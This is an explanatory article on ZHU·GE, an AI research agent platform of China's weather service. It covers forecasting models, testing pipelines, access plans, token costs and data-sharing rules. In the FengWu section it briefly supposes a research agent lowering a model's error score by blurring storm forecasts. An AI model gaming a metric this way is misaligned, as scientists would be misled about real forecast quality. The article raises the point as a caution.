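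Checking also takes some of the time AI saves. Hall reported that 89 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. The average saving was nearly seven hours a week, so a scientist who spent a quarter of that on checks would still save about five hours.

The survey relied on scientists' own estimates and recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. It did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were. A longer list of promising ideas isn't bad in itself, but according to Xinhua, Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, thinks that AI produces masses of plausible hypotheses, that most can't be verified, and that low-priority ones waste research resources.

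Some users may check too little. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, they asked for clarification, checking or changes after about one request in three. They may have checked other answers outside the chat, and many requests probably needed no checking. They also followed up more often on work that required greater expertise.

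Faster checking alone may not clear the backlog. If an agent produces 20 findings a week and its users can properly check two, tripling their speed still leaves 14 unchecked. Somebody has to choose which findings to check, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that this selection should begin before the agent uses computing time on an idea. It suggests weighing how plausible the idea is, what resources the test would need, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. By that standard, one large set of simulations with and without snow might be more useful than 50 new correlations from the same 40 years of data.

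## Could it improve China's weather forecasts?

ZHU·GE could improve forecasts indirectly, by helping scientists find and correct errors in the systems that produce them. Gao wrote that the platform would help turn scientific understanding into operational capability, meaning methods that forecasters use every day. But the launch reports do not name any forecasting system that ZHU·GE has improved, and a change to such a system usually needs months of testing before it affects a public forecast.

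### Which forecasting systems could use its research?

| System | Type | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Fenglei | AI | Severe storms over the next three hours |
| Fengqing | AI | Weather up to 15 days ahead |
| Fengshun | AI | The following weeks and the coming season |
| Fengyuan | AI | A base for forecasting directly from observations |
| Tongyun | AI | A common base for the specialised models |
| FengWu | AI, from Shanghai AI Laboratory | Global weather up to 14 days ahead |
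| CMA-GFS | Physics-based | The CMA's present global forecasts |
| MCV model | Physics-based | The next generation of global forecasts |

Fenglei is the weather service's name for NowcastNet, which Tsinghua University developed with the CMA's National Meteorological Centre. Older methods move the rain on the latest radar images along in a straight line, so they miss storms that grow or die on the way. Bi and Dai (2025) write in *人工智能在气象预报中的突破性进展与科学价值* that NowcastNet handles growth and decay much better and extended forecasts of severe storms from one hour to three. Dai works at the National Meteorological Centre, so this is partly a developer's assessment.

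In October 2026 the CMA released a storm model that uses satellite images, which also cover seas and mountains that radar can't reach. It takes two hours of images from a Fengyun-4 satellite, predicts how the clouds will develop and marks areas where severe storms may form. Xinhua's *首批风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (2026) reports that the model extends the warning time to four hours.

Beyond about two weeks, a forecast depends less on today's weather and more on slowly changing influences such as ocean temperature. A new predictor like snow on the Tibetan Plateau would therefore be most useful to Fengshun. How far ahead Fengshun's routine forecasts go is unclear. Qu describes its range as subseasonal to seasonal, but Huanqiu's account of an April 2026 press conference gives 60 days as the limit for Fenglei, Fengqing and Fengshun together.

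Fengyuan addresses a weakness of most AI weather models, which can't start from raw observations. They need a complete grid of the present weather, which weather services usually produce by combining observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. Errors in that forecast can carry over into the AI forecast. An "end-to-end" model like Fengyuan goes straight from observations to a forecast. The CMA released Fengyuan in December 2025 as an open-source base for research, according to WMO's *Meteorological AI science model "Fengyuan" of CMA released* (2025). But Luo and colleagues say the existing techniques for feeding large and varied streams of observations into AI models are primitive, which limits real-time forecasts.

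Tongyun is the newest of the CMA's AI models. The Xiong'an institute developed it with four national centres, including those for weather and climate, to combine two kinds of forecasting that had been largely separate. Its chief architect, Dou Zesheng, told Qu that sharing one base makes the specialised models cheaper to run and faster to improve. Qu's article gives no accuracy figures, and Luo and colleagues consider it unclear whether one AI framework can cover every timescale from hours to decades.

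A shared base would make ZHU·GE's research more valuable if it works, because one correction to Tongyun could improve several models at once. A mistake could also spread to those models, so the CMA would have to test each one again.

### FengWu, the laboratory's own model

Shanghai AI Laboratory worked on weather forecasting long before ZHU·GE. Its model FengWu predicts the global weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. A 14-day forecast takes 56 such steps. Small errors can build up, so the developers also trained FengWu to forecast from its own earlier predictions, which made it better at handling imperfect starting points.

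In *Fengwu*, a 2024 presentation, Bai and Zhang reported that the model extended useful forecasts of the large-scale weather pattern from 8.5 to 10.75 days. Meteorologists usually call such a forecast useful while its departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed departures. That is a fairly low standard, because by the rule for linear forecasts given earlier, a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a skill of at most 0.36.

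FengWu can produce a global ten-day forecast in about 30 seconds on one graphics card. According to Bai and Zhang, the National Meteorological Centre and the Hong Kong Observatory had both deployed it. The laboratory had also worked with the CMA on a finer version, FengWu-GHR, whose grid points are 0.09 degrees (about 10 kilometres) apart. Little detailed data was available, so the developers first trained this version on coarser ERA5 data and then adjusted it with detailed ECMWF data.

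According to the presentation, a check on tropical cyclones from September 2023, including Saola and Haikui, found that FengWu persistently made the storms too weak, as other AI models do.

The way developers train these models helps to explain why. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the other town will stay calm. A forecast of 40 for A and 0 for B is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 40 in both towns, and its squared errors add up to 3,200, so the average total is 1,600. A forecast of 20 for both towns is always wrong by 20 in each, so its total is always 800. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though its winds are only half as strong as the real storm's.

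A research agent could make the same mistake. If a scientist asks it to reduce FengWu's average error, it might find a change that improves the score by blurring the forecasts further. The scientist would have to tell it to check the strength of storms as well.

### The five-kilometre physics-based forecast

On 15 September 2026, the CMA's Earth System Modeling and Prediction Centre and the computer manufacturer Sugon announced a major advance in the centre's physics-based forecasting, according to Zhao Guangli (2026) in *国家超算互联网发布气象领域重大应用成果*. The centre's new global model produced a ten-day forecast at a resolution of 5 kilometres in about an hour, using 3,840 Chinese-made accelerator cards.

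The model uses the multi-moment constrained finite volume (MCV) method. Roughly, this method tracks several values within each grid box rather than one, and keeps them consistent with the box's total. This captures more detail without creating or losing air.

A 5-kilometre grid divides the Earth's surface into about 20 million squares, roughly 20 times as many as the points in a quarter-degree grid. Squares of this size can represent valleys and large storm clouds that would disappear within a 28-kilometre square. Many clouds are still too small to represent, so the model must estimate their effects.

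The result is mainly about speed. Zhao reported that the forecasts passed a batch of quality checks, but did not give their errors or compare them with those of CMA-GFS or ECMWF, so it is unclear how much better the finer forecasts are.

Halving the distance between grid points increases the work about eightfold, because there are four times as many boxes and the program has to take time steps half as long. A 1-kilometre grid would therefore need about 125 times as much computing as a 5-kilometre one. Finishing within an hour would take 480,000 cards if the work divided perfectly among them, but the cluster has about 100,000. The whole cluster could manage a resolution of roughly 1.7 kilometres in that time. The centre is testing a 3-kilometre version, which needs about 4.6 times as much computing as the 5-kilometre one.

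An agent might help by finding slow parts of the program. In the September run, the developers roughly tripled the performance of communication between the processors. An agent is suited to this kind of work because it can measure the result of each change immediately. It would still have to check that the faster program simulates the same weather.

### From an idea to a routine forecast

Suppose a global model predicts that summer thunderstorms in eastern China start around noon, while rain gauges show that most start in the late afternoon. A scientist asks ZHU·GE to find out why and correct the error. Weather services typically follow the steps below, though the CMA may arrange them differently.

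The agent first compares past forecasts with the rain gauge readings. It finds that the error is largest on hot, dry days and traces it to the rule for when storm clouds form. The model includes such a rule because most clouds are smaller than its grid boxes. In this example, the rule starts a storm as soon as the air near the ground is warm enough to rise. Real clouds mix with the drier air around them, and many evaporate before one grows tall enough to produce heavy rain. The agent proposes stronger mixing in the rule, which delays the storms.

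It then needs hindcasts, or forecasts for past dates, to test the change. At the speed of the September run, ten-day forecasts from each of the 276 days in three summers (June to August) would take 11.5 days on 3,840 cards. Two-day forecasts are long enough to check the timing of storms and would take about 2.3 days, but testing 20 versions of the rule this way would take 46 days. The agent could run the first tests on a coarser grid, although a rule that works there may not work on a finer one.

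AI weather models are much quicker to test. FengWu could produce the 276 ten-day forecasts in 2.3 hours on a single card. But to correct an error, developers usually have to retrain the model, which takes far longer than running it.

The new version and the current system must forecast the same days from the same starting conditions. Otherwise, one might do better only because it had weather that was easier to predict. The comparison should also cover more than thunderstorms, because stronger mixing could correct their timing in eastern China but leave too little rain over the tropical oceans, and that error could spread to other regions within days.

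Small gains take many forecasts to confirm. Suppose the new version reduces the average error by 1 per cent, but the difference between the versions typically varies by 10 per cent from day to day. The number of independent days needed before the gain exceeds the usual margin of error of two standard errors is:

(2 × 10 ÷ 1)² = 400

A test of 100 days would be enough to detect a gain of 2 per cent. Hindcasts can supply 400 summer days from the archive, but a live trial would need more than four summers to collect as many. Weather often persists for several days, so the number of days needed would be higher in both cases.

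Next, the weather service runs the new version every day alongside the current system, which still produces the public forecasts. The trial is mainly meant to find problems that hindcasts can't show, rather than to measure a small gain. In live forecasting, satellite data may arrive late or a radar may fail, and the computer still has to finish on time.

This trial is only useful during thunderstorm season, so if the change is ready in October, the trial has to wait until late the following spring. An agent that finishes the change in April instead of August may therefore save a whole year, because the trial could cover that summer, but finishing in November instead of January would save no time.

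Testing forecasts of rarer events takes even longer. About seven typhoons a year make landfall in China, so collecting 30 landfalls would take over four years. The CMA can test several changes in the same season, but that doesn't shorten the wait for enough events.

Experienced forecasters may already know that the old model starts storms too early and move the predicted start times later by hand. If they do the same with the corrected model, their forecasts will be too late. They need time to learn how the new version behaves, especially when it disagrees with the old one. They may also notice an error that hardly affects the model's average accuracy but matters to the public, such as failing to predict the summer's most violent storm.

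The last step is for the weather service to adopt the new version. Other programs, such as flood models, may correct for the old version's errors, so the service has to check those too. It also needs a way to return to the old version if something goes wrong.

| Step | What an agent can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Searching papers, comparing forecasts with gauges | Checking that the explanation is right |
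| Running hindcasts | Writing code, starting runs, sorting results | Computing, and training if it is an AI model |
| Comparing versions | Calculating scores for each region and season | Deciding which gains justify which losses |
| Trial alongside | Finding failures and unusual cases each day | Waiting for a season of storms |
| Forecasters' judgement | Selecting past cases to study | Gaining experience with the new version |
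| Adoption | Testing connected programs, writing instructions | Training staff and approving the change |

The agent would probably save the most time in the first three steps. It could also make the later steps more useful, for instance by sending forecasters ten informative cases instead of a list of 400. But if one live season is necessary, the process would take more than a few weeks even if the agent did all its own work instantly.

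### Has an AI agent improved a weather model?

ZHU·GE's developers say that it can build and improve scientific models, but they have not published an example with a measured gain. None of the tests of EarthLink, ClimateAgent and TerraBench required an agent to produce a forecasting model that beat an existing one. Luo and colleagues say that agents that design and run their own experiments are part of the field's future.

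The Qiushi Engine's computer science projects are a closer comparison, since AI weather models are neural networks and improving them is partly a programming task. The engine's few complete successes make it plausible that a similar agent could sometimes improve a forecasting model. But the engine often skipped the repeated runs and statistical checks needed to confirm a gain as small as 1 per cent.

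Without those checks, a worthless change could look like an improvement by chance. In the thunderstorm example, the margin of error for 400 independent days is 1 per cent, but the best of 200 worthless changes would look about 1.4 per cent better if their results were independent.

The baseline matters too. If an agent spent a month tuning its new model and compared it with an old one that nobody had tuned for years, the new model could perform better because of the extra tuning rather than a better design. A fair experiment would give both models the same data and a similar amount of tuning. It would also compare the agent's work with that of human developers who had the same computing power.

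Early success seems most likely to come from small corrections to existing forecasts. For example, an agent could find that a model's forecasts for a certain valley are usually two degrees too warm on clear nights, and subtract the difference. Such a correction needs little computing and can be tested every clear night. A better forecast of summer rain would be more valuable but much slower to test.

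### Where the platform fits in official plans

The CMA's strategy for 2025 to 2035 combines physics-based forecasting with AI. By 2030, the CMA wants its next-generation models in routine use and a common framework for its AI models. By 2035, it wants a complete Earth system forecasting system with kilometre-scale global forecasts and hundred-metre-scale forecasts for selected areas, Sun Ye reported.

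The strategy also proposes a centre for integrating research results and putting them into use, along with an alliance for innovation in Earth system forecasting, according to Liu Shiping's *确定2035年目标!我国发布地球系统预报发展战略* (2025). The centre could help ZHU·GE more than extra computing power would if the platform produces ideas faster than forecasters can test them.

In July 2026, the CMA presented the national meteorological plan for 2026 to 2030. Gao's *《全国气象发展“十五五”规划》印发* (2026) lists Earth system forecasting and the wider use of AI among the plan's four main campaigns. ZHU·GE would support both, although these accounts of the plans were all published before its launch and do not mention it.

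The CMA has already made progress towards some of its goals:

| Official target | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global physics-based forecasts at 5 km by 2030, with 1 km for regions and 500 m for key areas | A 5 km global run in about an hour, with no routine service announced |
| A common framework for AI models by 2030 | Tongyun shown in November and already in use to improve Fengshun |
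| Useful global forecasts beyond nine days by 2030 | FengWu at 10.75 days by one measure, according to its developers |
| More than 50 minutes' warning of local severe weather by 2030 | AI models that look three to four hours ahead |
| Kilometre-scale global Earth system forecasts by 2035 | Tests of a 3 km model of the atmosphere |

The CMA appears to have already met two of these targets, but the figures may not be comparable. *中国气象局:到2030年 全球天气预报有效预报时效将达到9天以上* (Wu and Liu, 2026) reports the nine-day target but does not specify how the CMA will measure it. The target may apply to the physics-based system or to routine forecasts, which are harder than a developer's test.

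Liu Shiping's *这份规划，为“十五五”气象观测建设划重点* (2026), an article on the five-year plan for weather observation, gives the 50-minute target. A model forecast that marks a large area where storms may form in four hours is too broad to justify telling a particular town to take shelter. If officials warned the whole area that early, most towns might see no storm, and people could start to ignore the warnings. An agent could help by studying which early signs distinguish storms that became dangerous from those that did not.

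Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap to boost climate services with technology* (2026) describes the CMA's August 2026 plan for climate services, under which national institutions develop AI-based prediction tools, provinces provide detailed local forecasts and risk assessments, and cities and counties apply the results. Each province might therefore need to retest a method that ZHU·GE developed from national data, because a rule that works on the Yangtze plain may fail in the mountains of Yunnan.

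The official programme closest to the hypothetical trial above is a competition for AI forecasting models. The CMA launched its second round on 29 April 2026 to speed up the move from research to routine use, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026). The competition has separate categories for forecasts covering the next three hours, up to 15 days, and 15 to 60 days. Teams from around the world can take part, running their own models on data from the organisers, who collect and check the forecasts centrally. Zhao Guangli reported that too few AI models had reached effective routine use and that the field lacked common standards.

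The second round also tests ensembles for the first time. In an ensemble, a model makes many slightly different forecasts. If 30 out of 50 show heavy rain, the forecast chance is 60 per cent. The organisers can check such forecasts by taking all the days with a 60 per cent chance and seeing whether heavy rain fell on about 60 per cent of them. Ensembles would help with the storm that might hit either town, because half the forecasts can show a strong storm in A and the other half a strong storm in B, instead of a weak one in both.

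ZHU·GE does not issue forecasts, so it would not fit any of the three categories, but a team could enter a model built with the platform's help. If the organisers compared that model with the team's earlier one on the same days, the result would be much better evidence of ZHU·GE's value for forecasting than anything in the launch reports.

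## Who can use it, and how open is it compared with similar platforms?

The China Meteorological Administration (CMA) plans to extend ZHU·GE to all its research and operational units, then to universities and institutes in a national alliance, and may later offer it abroad. The launch reports do not mention a public release of the platform's language model, its code or the data the CMA authorised for it.

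### The order of access

Gao reported that ZHU·GE will open in three stages. It will first serve the weather service's own research and operational units, which could include climate institutes and provincial forecasting offices. It will then open to members of the 全国气象科教融合创新联盟, an alliance for weather research and education, whose universities and research institutes can use it through a "research token" service. Later, the developers will explore an international service.

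All three stages were still plans at the launch. The last is the vaguest, since the plan is only to explore a service. Neither Gao nor Yicai gave a date, price or quota for any stage, or explained how to apply. It is also unclear whether the weather service's own units will have token limits, and whether companies or scientists outside the alliance can get access.

Little is public about the alliance's role. Gao and Yicai did not list its members, so a university department could not tell from their reports whether it qualifies. The CMA's general guidance on working with universities, *中国气象局关于加强新时代新征程局校合作工作的指导意见*, calls for joint innovation to make China more self-reliant in weather science and to train more specialists. ZHU·GE could serve both aims if students learned to do research with the data and tools that the weather service uses.

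### How a token service works

A token is often a whole word in English or a character or two in Chinese. A token service counts the tokens that go into and come out of the language model, then charges per million tokens or deducts the total from an allowance.

Research agents use far more tokens than chatbots, because the software typically sends the model the whole history of the task again in every round. Suppose the history starts at 5,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000. Over n rounds, the model reads this many tokens:

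5,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2

| Rounds | Tokens read |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 5.5 million |
| 200 | 20.9 million |

Doubling the length of a study therefore almost quadruples the bill. Developers can reduce the cost by shortening the history or charging less for text the model has already processed. Even so, the two Qiushi Engine runs described earlier used 15 million and 103 million tokens.

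The size of the quota could affect how carefully people work. With 20 million tokens, a group could run three different 100-round studies, or run one study three times to see whether the agent reaches the same conclusion. A tight quota makes repeat runs harder to justify, but it would also discourage users from letting an agent try 50 variations of an idea until one looks convincing.

Token counts are a poor measure of computing time. An agent might need only a few hundred tokens to request 144 simulations of a summer, half with extra snow and half without, but the simulations could occupy a large computer for days. If ZHU·GE can run such experiments, the China Meteorological Administration would probably need a separate limit on computing time.

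### China's rules on sharing weather data

Several Chinese rules affect foreign access to weather data. None of those described here mentions ZHU·GE, and the launch reports do not explain how the rules would apply to an international service.

The CMA's trial rules for its Fengyun satellites, *风云气象卫星数据管理办法（试行）* (2018), show how the administration distinguishes between kinds of data:

| Category | What it contains | Who can get it |
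|---|---|---|
| Basic | Processed data and standard products from the ground system | All users, free |
| Custom | Data reworked or compiled for a particular user | Users who request it, sometimes for a fee |
| Internal | Raw instrument data and data from experimental instruments | Developers of the satellites and instruments |
| Secret | Data involving state secrets, national security or public security | In principle, nobody outside |

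Under the rules, "free" means that users don't pay for the data, though they may have to pay for copying and delivery. A foreign university doing public-interest research gets basic data on the same terms as a Chinese one, while a foreign company needs a contract. Members of the WMO can get basic data free under the organisation's resolutions. Other international organisations have to negotiate an exchange that benefits both sides.

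The organisation that supplies the data must also get the CMA's approval before signing an agreement with a foreign user. Anything beyond basic data goes through a separate review.

A foreign scientist could study storms with processed images from the main camera on Fengyun-4, which the rules list as basic data, but could not get the camera's raw data stream. These were trial rules, so the CMA may have revised them since 2018.

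A broader regulation covers weather observations. *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Meteorological Observation and Data* (2022), a summary in InforMEA's international database of environmental law, lists it as still in force. Foreign organisations and individuals who collect, obtain, provide or use weather data within China's territory must work with relevant Chinese organisations. They also need permission to set up a weather station. The regulation's stated aims include protecting national security.

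The summary refers to activities within China and the sea areas under its jurisdiction. It leaves unclear what would apply to a scientist in Kenya who queries a computer in Hebei and receives a chart.

Foreign scientists can already get a lot of Chinese data without ZHU·GE. In September 2025 the CMA published its first catalogue of climate products for international sharing, *中国气候数据产品国际共享目录（第一批）*. It includes observations from Chinese weather stations since 1951. The surface dataset includes temperature, rainfall, humidity, wind and pressure. Users can get the products from the World Meteorological Centre's Beijing website or the English version of the CMA's data site.

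A foreign scientist could therefore use Chinese station records to test the rainfall half of the plateau snow question, and might get the snow data from satellites. How well this works would depend on how many stations the catalogue covers, since a few hundred stations could miss storms that the full network records.

According to WMO, the CMA's April 2026 catalogue contains forecasts ranging from the next few hours to the coming season, and real-time ocean analyses. These would help someone compare China's forecasts with another country's, but they do not replace decades of original observations.

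### The international data policy

Weather crosses borders, so every forecasting service depends on observations from other countries. In 2021, the WMO's members adopted a policy on exchanging Earth system data. It requires them to share **core data** without charge or conditions on use. They should also share **recommended data**, but may attach conditions, such as a ban on commercial use.

The difference between "must" and "should" is important because the core can be small compared with everything a country collects. For surface weather stations, the WMO's basic global network requires observations about every 200 kilometres. China's land area is about 9.6 million square kilometres, so the minimum is roughly:

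9,600,000 ÷ (200 × 200) = 240 stations

China could meet this requirement with about 0.24 per cent of its more than 100,000 ground stations, although core data also include balloon measurements and some forecast products. The boundary between core and recommended data can also change. WMO (2023) notes in its manual on the global observing system that a June 2024 update introduced core and recommended satellite data.

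In November 2022 Zhang Wenjian, writing on behalf of the WMO's secretary-general, sent members separate guidance on sharing historical observations from land stations, ships, buoys and weather balloons (*关于共享历史数据的指导意见*, 2022). He explained that scientists need these records to understand human-caused climate change and work out its part in extreme events. He asked members to include readings they did not exchange at the time because communications failed.

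The 2021 policy concerns data. It does not require a weather service to let foreigners use its research software or computers, so the CMA could follow the policy and still restrict ZHU·GE to Chinese institutions.

### How open are similar platforms?

A platform can let the public use it, download its language model, read its code or get its data, and it may be open in some of these ways but not others.

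**Fenghe**, the CMA's language model for weather services, is the clearest example of an open model from one of ZHU·GE's developers. Gao reported in *中国气象局发布“风和”模型 启动全球开源计划* (2026) that the CMA had put the model's complete weights (the numbers that determine its responses) on GitHub, Hugging Face and ModelScope. The CMA also offers a standard interface for other software, a cloud service and help with custom installations.

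Anyone who downloads the weights can keep using the same version even if the CMA later changes or withdraws it, so scientists can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Fenghe has on the order of 100 billion parameters, which take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a user would need at least three graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the weights would reduce the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality.

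The CMA's *Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off* (2026) lists the Chinese AI company Z.AI among Fenghe's developers. Z.AI makes the GLM language models, so its involvement supports the earlier inference that the CMA adapted an existing model.

Neither Gao nor the CMA lists Fenghe's training text among the released material, so outsiders may be able to run and modify the model without seeing the text it was trained on. The CMA already serves users abroad with an international version of Fenghe, which Xinhua reported answers questions about weather and risk in Chinese and English as part of the United Nations' Early Warnings for All initiative. This makes an international version of ZHU·GE more plausible, but answering a farmer's question about tomorrow's rain takes much less data and computing than a research project.

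Guo and colleagues gave the address of a public website for **EarthLink** in their 2025 paper and wrote that they wanted EarthLink to become a global, open resource. Users can see the programs it writes, and many of the climate simulations it analyses are available elsewhere, so another scientist could rerun a program without EarthLink. But the 2025 version uses closed OpenAI models. If OpenAI withdraws one, nobody outside the company can reproduce how the agent used it to plan an analysis.

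Specialists can apply for access to **the Chinese earthquake agent**. Applicants mostly wanted to make standard maps, find data quickly, and analyse data and write reports. People's Daily reported who had applied but not how many got access, and did not mention public code or weights.

The agent relies on Diting, a separate AI model that its developers trained on more than 26 million earthquake recordings. They built the first version of the Diting dataset by cleaning observations from 2013 to 2020 and removing sensitive information. A weather service could do the same before giving outsiders access, but it would have to be careful about what it changes. It could remove the operator's name from a station record without harming research, but shifting the station's position by a few kilometres could put it in another valley.

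**GeoGPT and OneEarth** come from Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in eastern China. GeoGPT is an AI model for the Earth sciences that extracts and connects information from the geological maps, satellite material and papers a user gives it. OneEarth is a broader service that the lab and its partners are building around such models. Zhejiang Daily's *让AI学会“探秘地球”* (2026) reports that the lab and its partners have collected more than 3 petabytes of data and made over 1,000 agents for Earth science. They plan to open OneEarth to more research institutions and companies.

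UNESCO has included GeoGPT in a programme of large scientific projects for sustainable development, and the plan is for a service open to the whole world. Zhejiang Daily did not say how much of the data outsiders can download or whether they can inspect the models.

Computer scientists and weather scientists at the University of California San Diego have built an early agent that answers plain-English questions about the output of AI weather models. UC San Diego's *New AI Agent Could Transform How Scientists Study Weather and Climate* lists wider access to Earth science among the agent's possible benefits. The developers describe the work as first steps and hope to extend it to climate science, so the agent appears to have a narrower purpose than ZHU·GE.

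NASA and Microsoft introduced Earth Copilot in November 2024 to help people find and explore NASA's Earth data by asking questions. At first only NASA's scientists and researchers could try it. Google's Earth AI includes an agent, based on its Gemini models, that combines satellite images, weather forecasts and population maps. Google gave selected testers access in 2025. Access to both tools may have widened since.

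| Platform | Who can use it | Model and code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZHU·GE | Weather service, then alliance members; foreign access undecided | No release announced | Public data plus data authorised by the CMA |
| Fenghe | Anyone able to run it, or through online services | Weights public | No release of training text announced |
| EarthLink | Users of its public website | Closed OpenAI models in 2025; users see the analysis programs | Includes public climate simulations |
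| Earthquake agent | Specialists can apply for a trial | No release reported | Uses official earthquake catalogues |
| GeoGPT and OneEarth | Wider access planned for institutions and companies | No details in Zhejiang Daily | More than 3 petabytes; public share unclear |
| Earth Copilot | NASA scientists and researchers at first | Used closed OpenAI models at launch | NASA's public Earth data |
| Google Earth AI agent | Selected testers in 2025 | Closed Gemini models | Public and company data |

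ZHU·GE's restricted start is therefore fairly ordinary. NASA and Google also began with small groups, which lets developers find faults before thousands of people rely on the results. ZHU·GE differs more in who can get the underlying data. Scientists without access to Earth Copilot could still download NASA's satellite records and analyse them without it, but those without access to ZHU·GE may have no other way to get some of the CMA's authorised records.

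### Why would a weather service want control?

Weather data have both military and civilian uses. China's Meteorology Law, *中华人民共和国气象法（2016年修订）* (2016), lists national defence among the purposes of weather work, along with the economy, social development and people's lives. It also requires weather services to put public service first, which can be an argument both for sharing data and for protecting the forecasting system.

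An agent makes sensitive records harder to protect, because blocking downloads is not enough. Suppose a user may see regional averages but not the readings from individual stations. The user asks for the average temperature of ten stations, which is 21.0 degrees, and then for the average without one of them, which is 20.8. The missing reading follows at once:

10 × 21.0 − 9 × 20.8 = 22.8 degrees

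Answers that are harmless individually could reveal restricted data when combined. To prevent this, the platform would have to compare new requests with earlier ones, round its answers or refuse averages over small groups. These measures can also hinder honest research on a single valley.

Computing is another reason to limit outside access. With a one-sentence request, an outside user could have an agent start hundreds of simulations, which could delay forecasts that have to finish on time. The CMA could run research on separate machines or give forecasts priority, but somebody would still have to pay for the machines. Agents also write new programs for each question, so the CMA would need to stop faulty or malicious code from damaging the archive or reading restricted files.

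Weather services have also long worried about who profits from their data. An older WMO text on data exchange, published by Tudor Rose, covers cases where a country's weather service considers itself affected by companies' commercial use of its data, particularly in developing countries. A service that pays for thousands of stations may object if a foreign company sells forecasts based on their data and contributes nothing. But the text also recognises that weather services depend on stable, cooperative exchange with one another. A country that heavily restricts its own data gives its neighbours a reason to do the same.

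### What do outside scientists need?

Outside scientists could do some checks without full access to ZHU·GE. In the plateau snow study, the agent's users could publish the average snow for each of 40 springs and the average rain for each of 40 summers, without the CMA having to reveal any station readings. With those 80 numbers, anyone could repeat the correlation, remove the trends and see whether one unusual year produced the result.

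The averages would not show whether the agent had left out a broken gauge, used the wrong months or missed a station's move to higher ground. To check, a scientist needs the original records and the programs that processed them. GeoGPT's team estimates that more than 70 per cent of the information in the Earth sciences is in original observations rather than the text of papers, Zhejiang Daily reported.

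*The Beijing Declaration on Research Data* argues that research data should be "as open as possible on a global basis" and warns against fragmented and closed systems. "As possible" allows for exceptions, and outside scientists can check a result without access to all the data. For example, a scientist could send a program to the CMA, which would run it on the restricted records and return the answer after checking that it reveals nothing sensitive. The scientist could use this method to test a different set of months or leave out suspicious stations.

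This arrangement works best if outsiders can also see the file names, units and station histories, because otherwise they would not know what to test. It also depends on the CMA agreeing to run programs that might contradict its own findings. An independent reviewer with full access, perhaps a scientist from a university in the alliance, could help with that.

Access alone would not guarantee that scientists can repeat a result. If the developers replace the language model, the same question may lead to a different plan and a different answer. They would need to keep the old version available, or at least save the plan and programs from each study. Saved programs are more useful than the old version for checking a conclusion, because another scientist can run them on a different computer without using any tokens.
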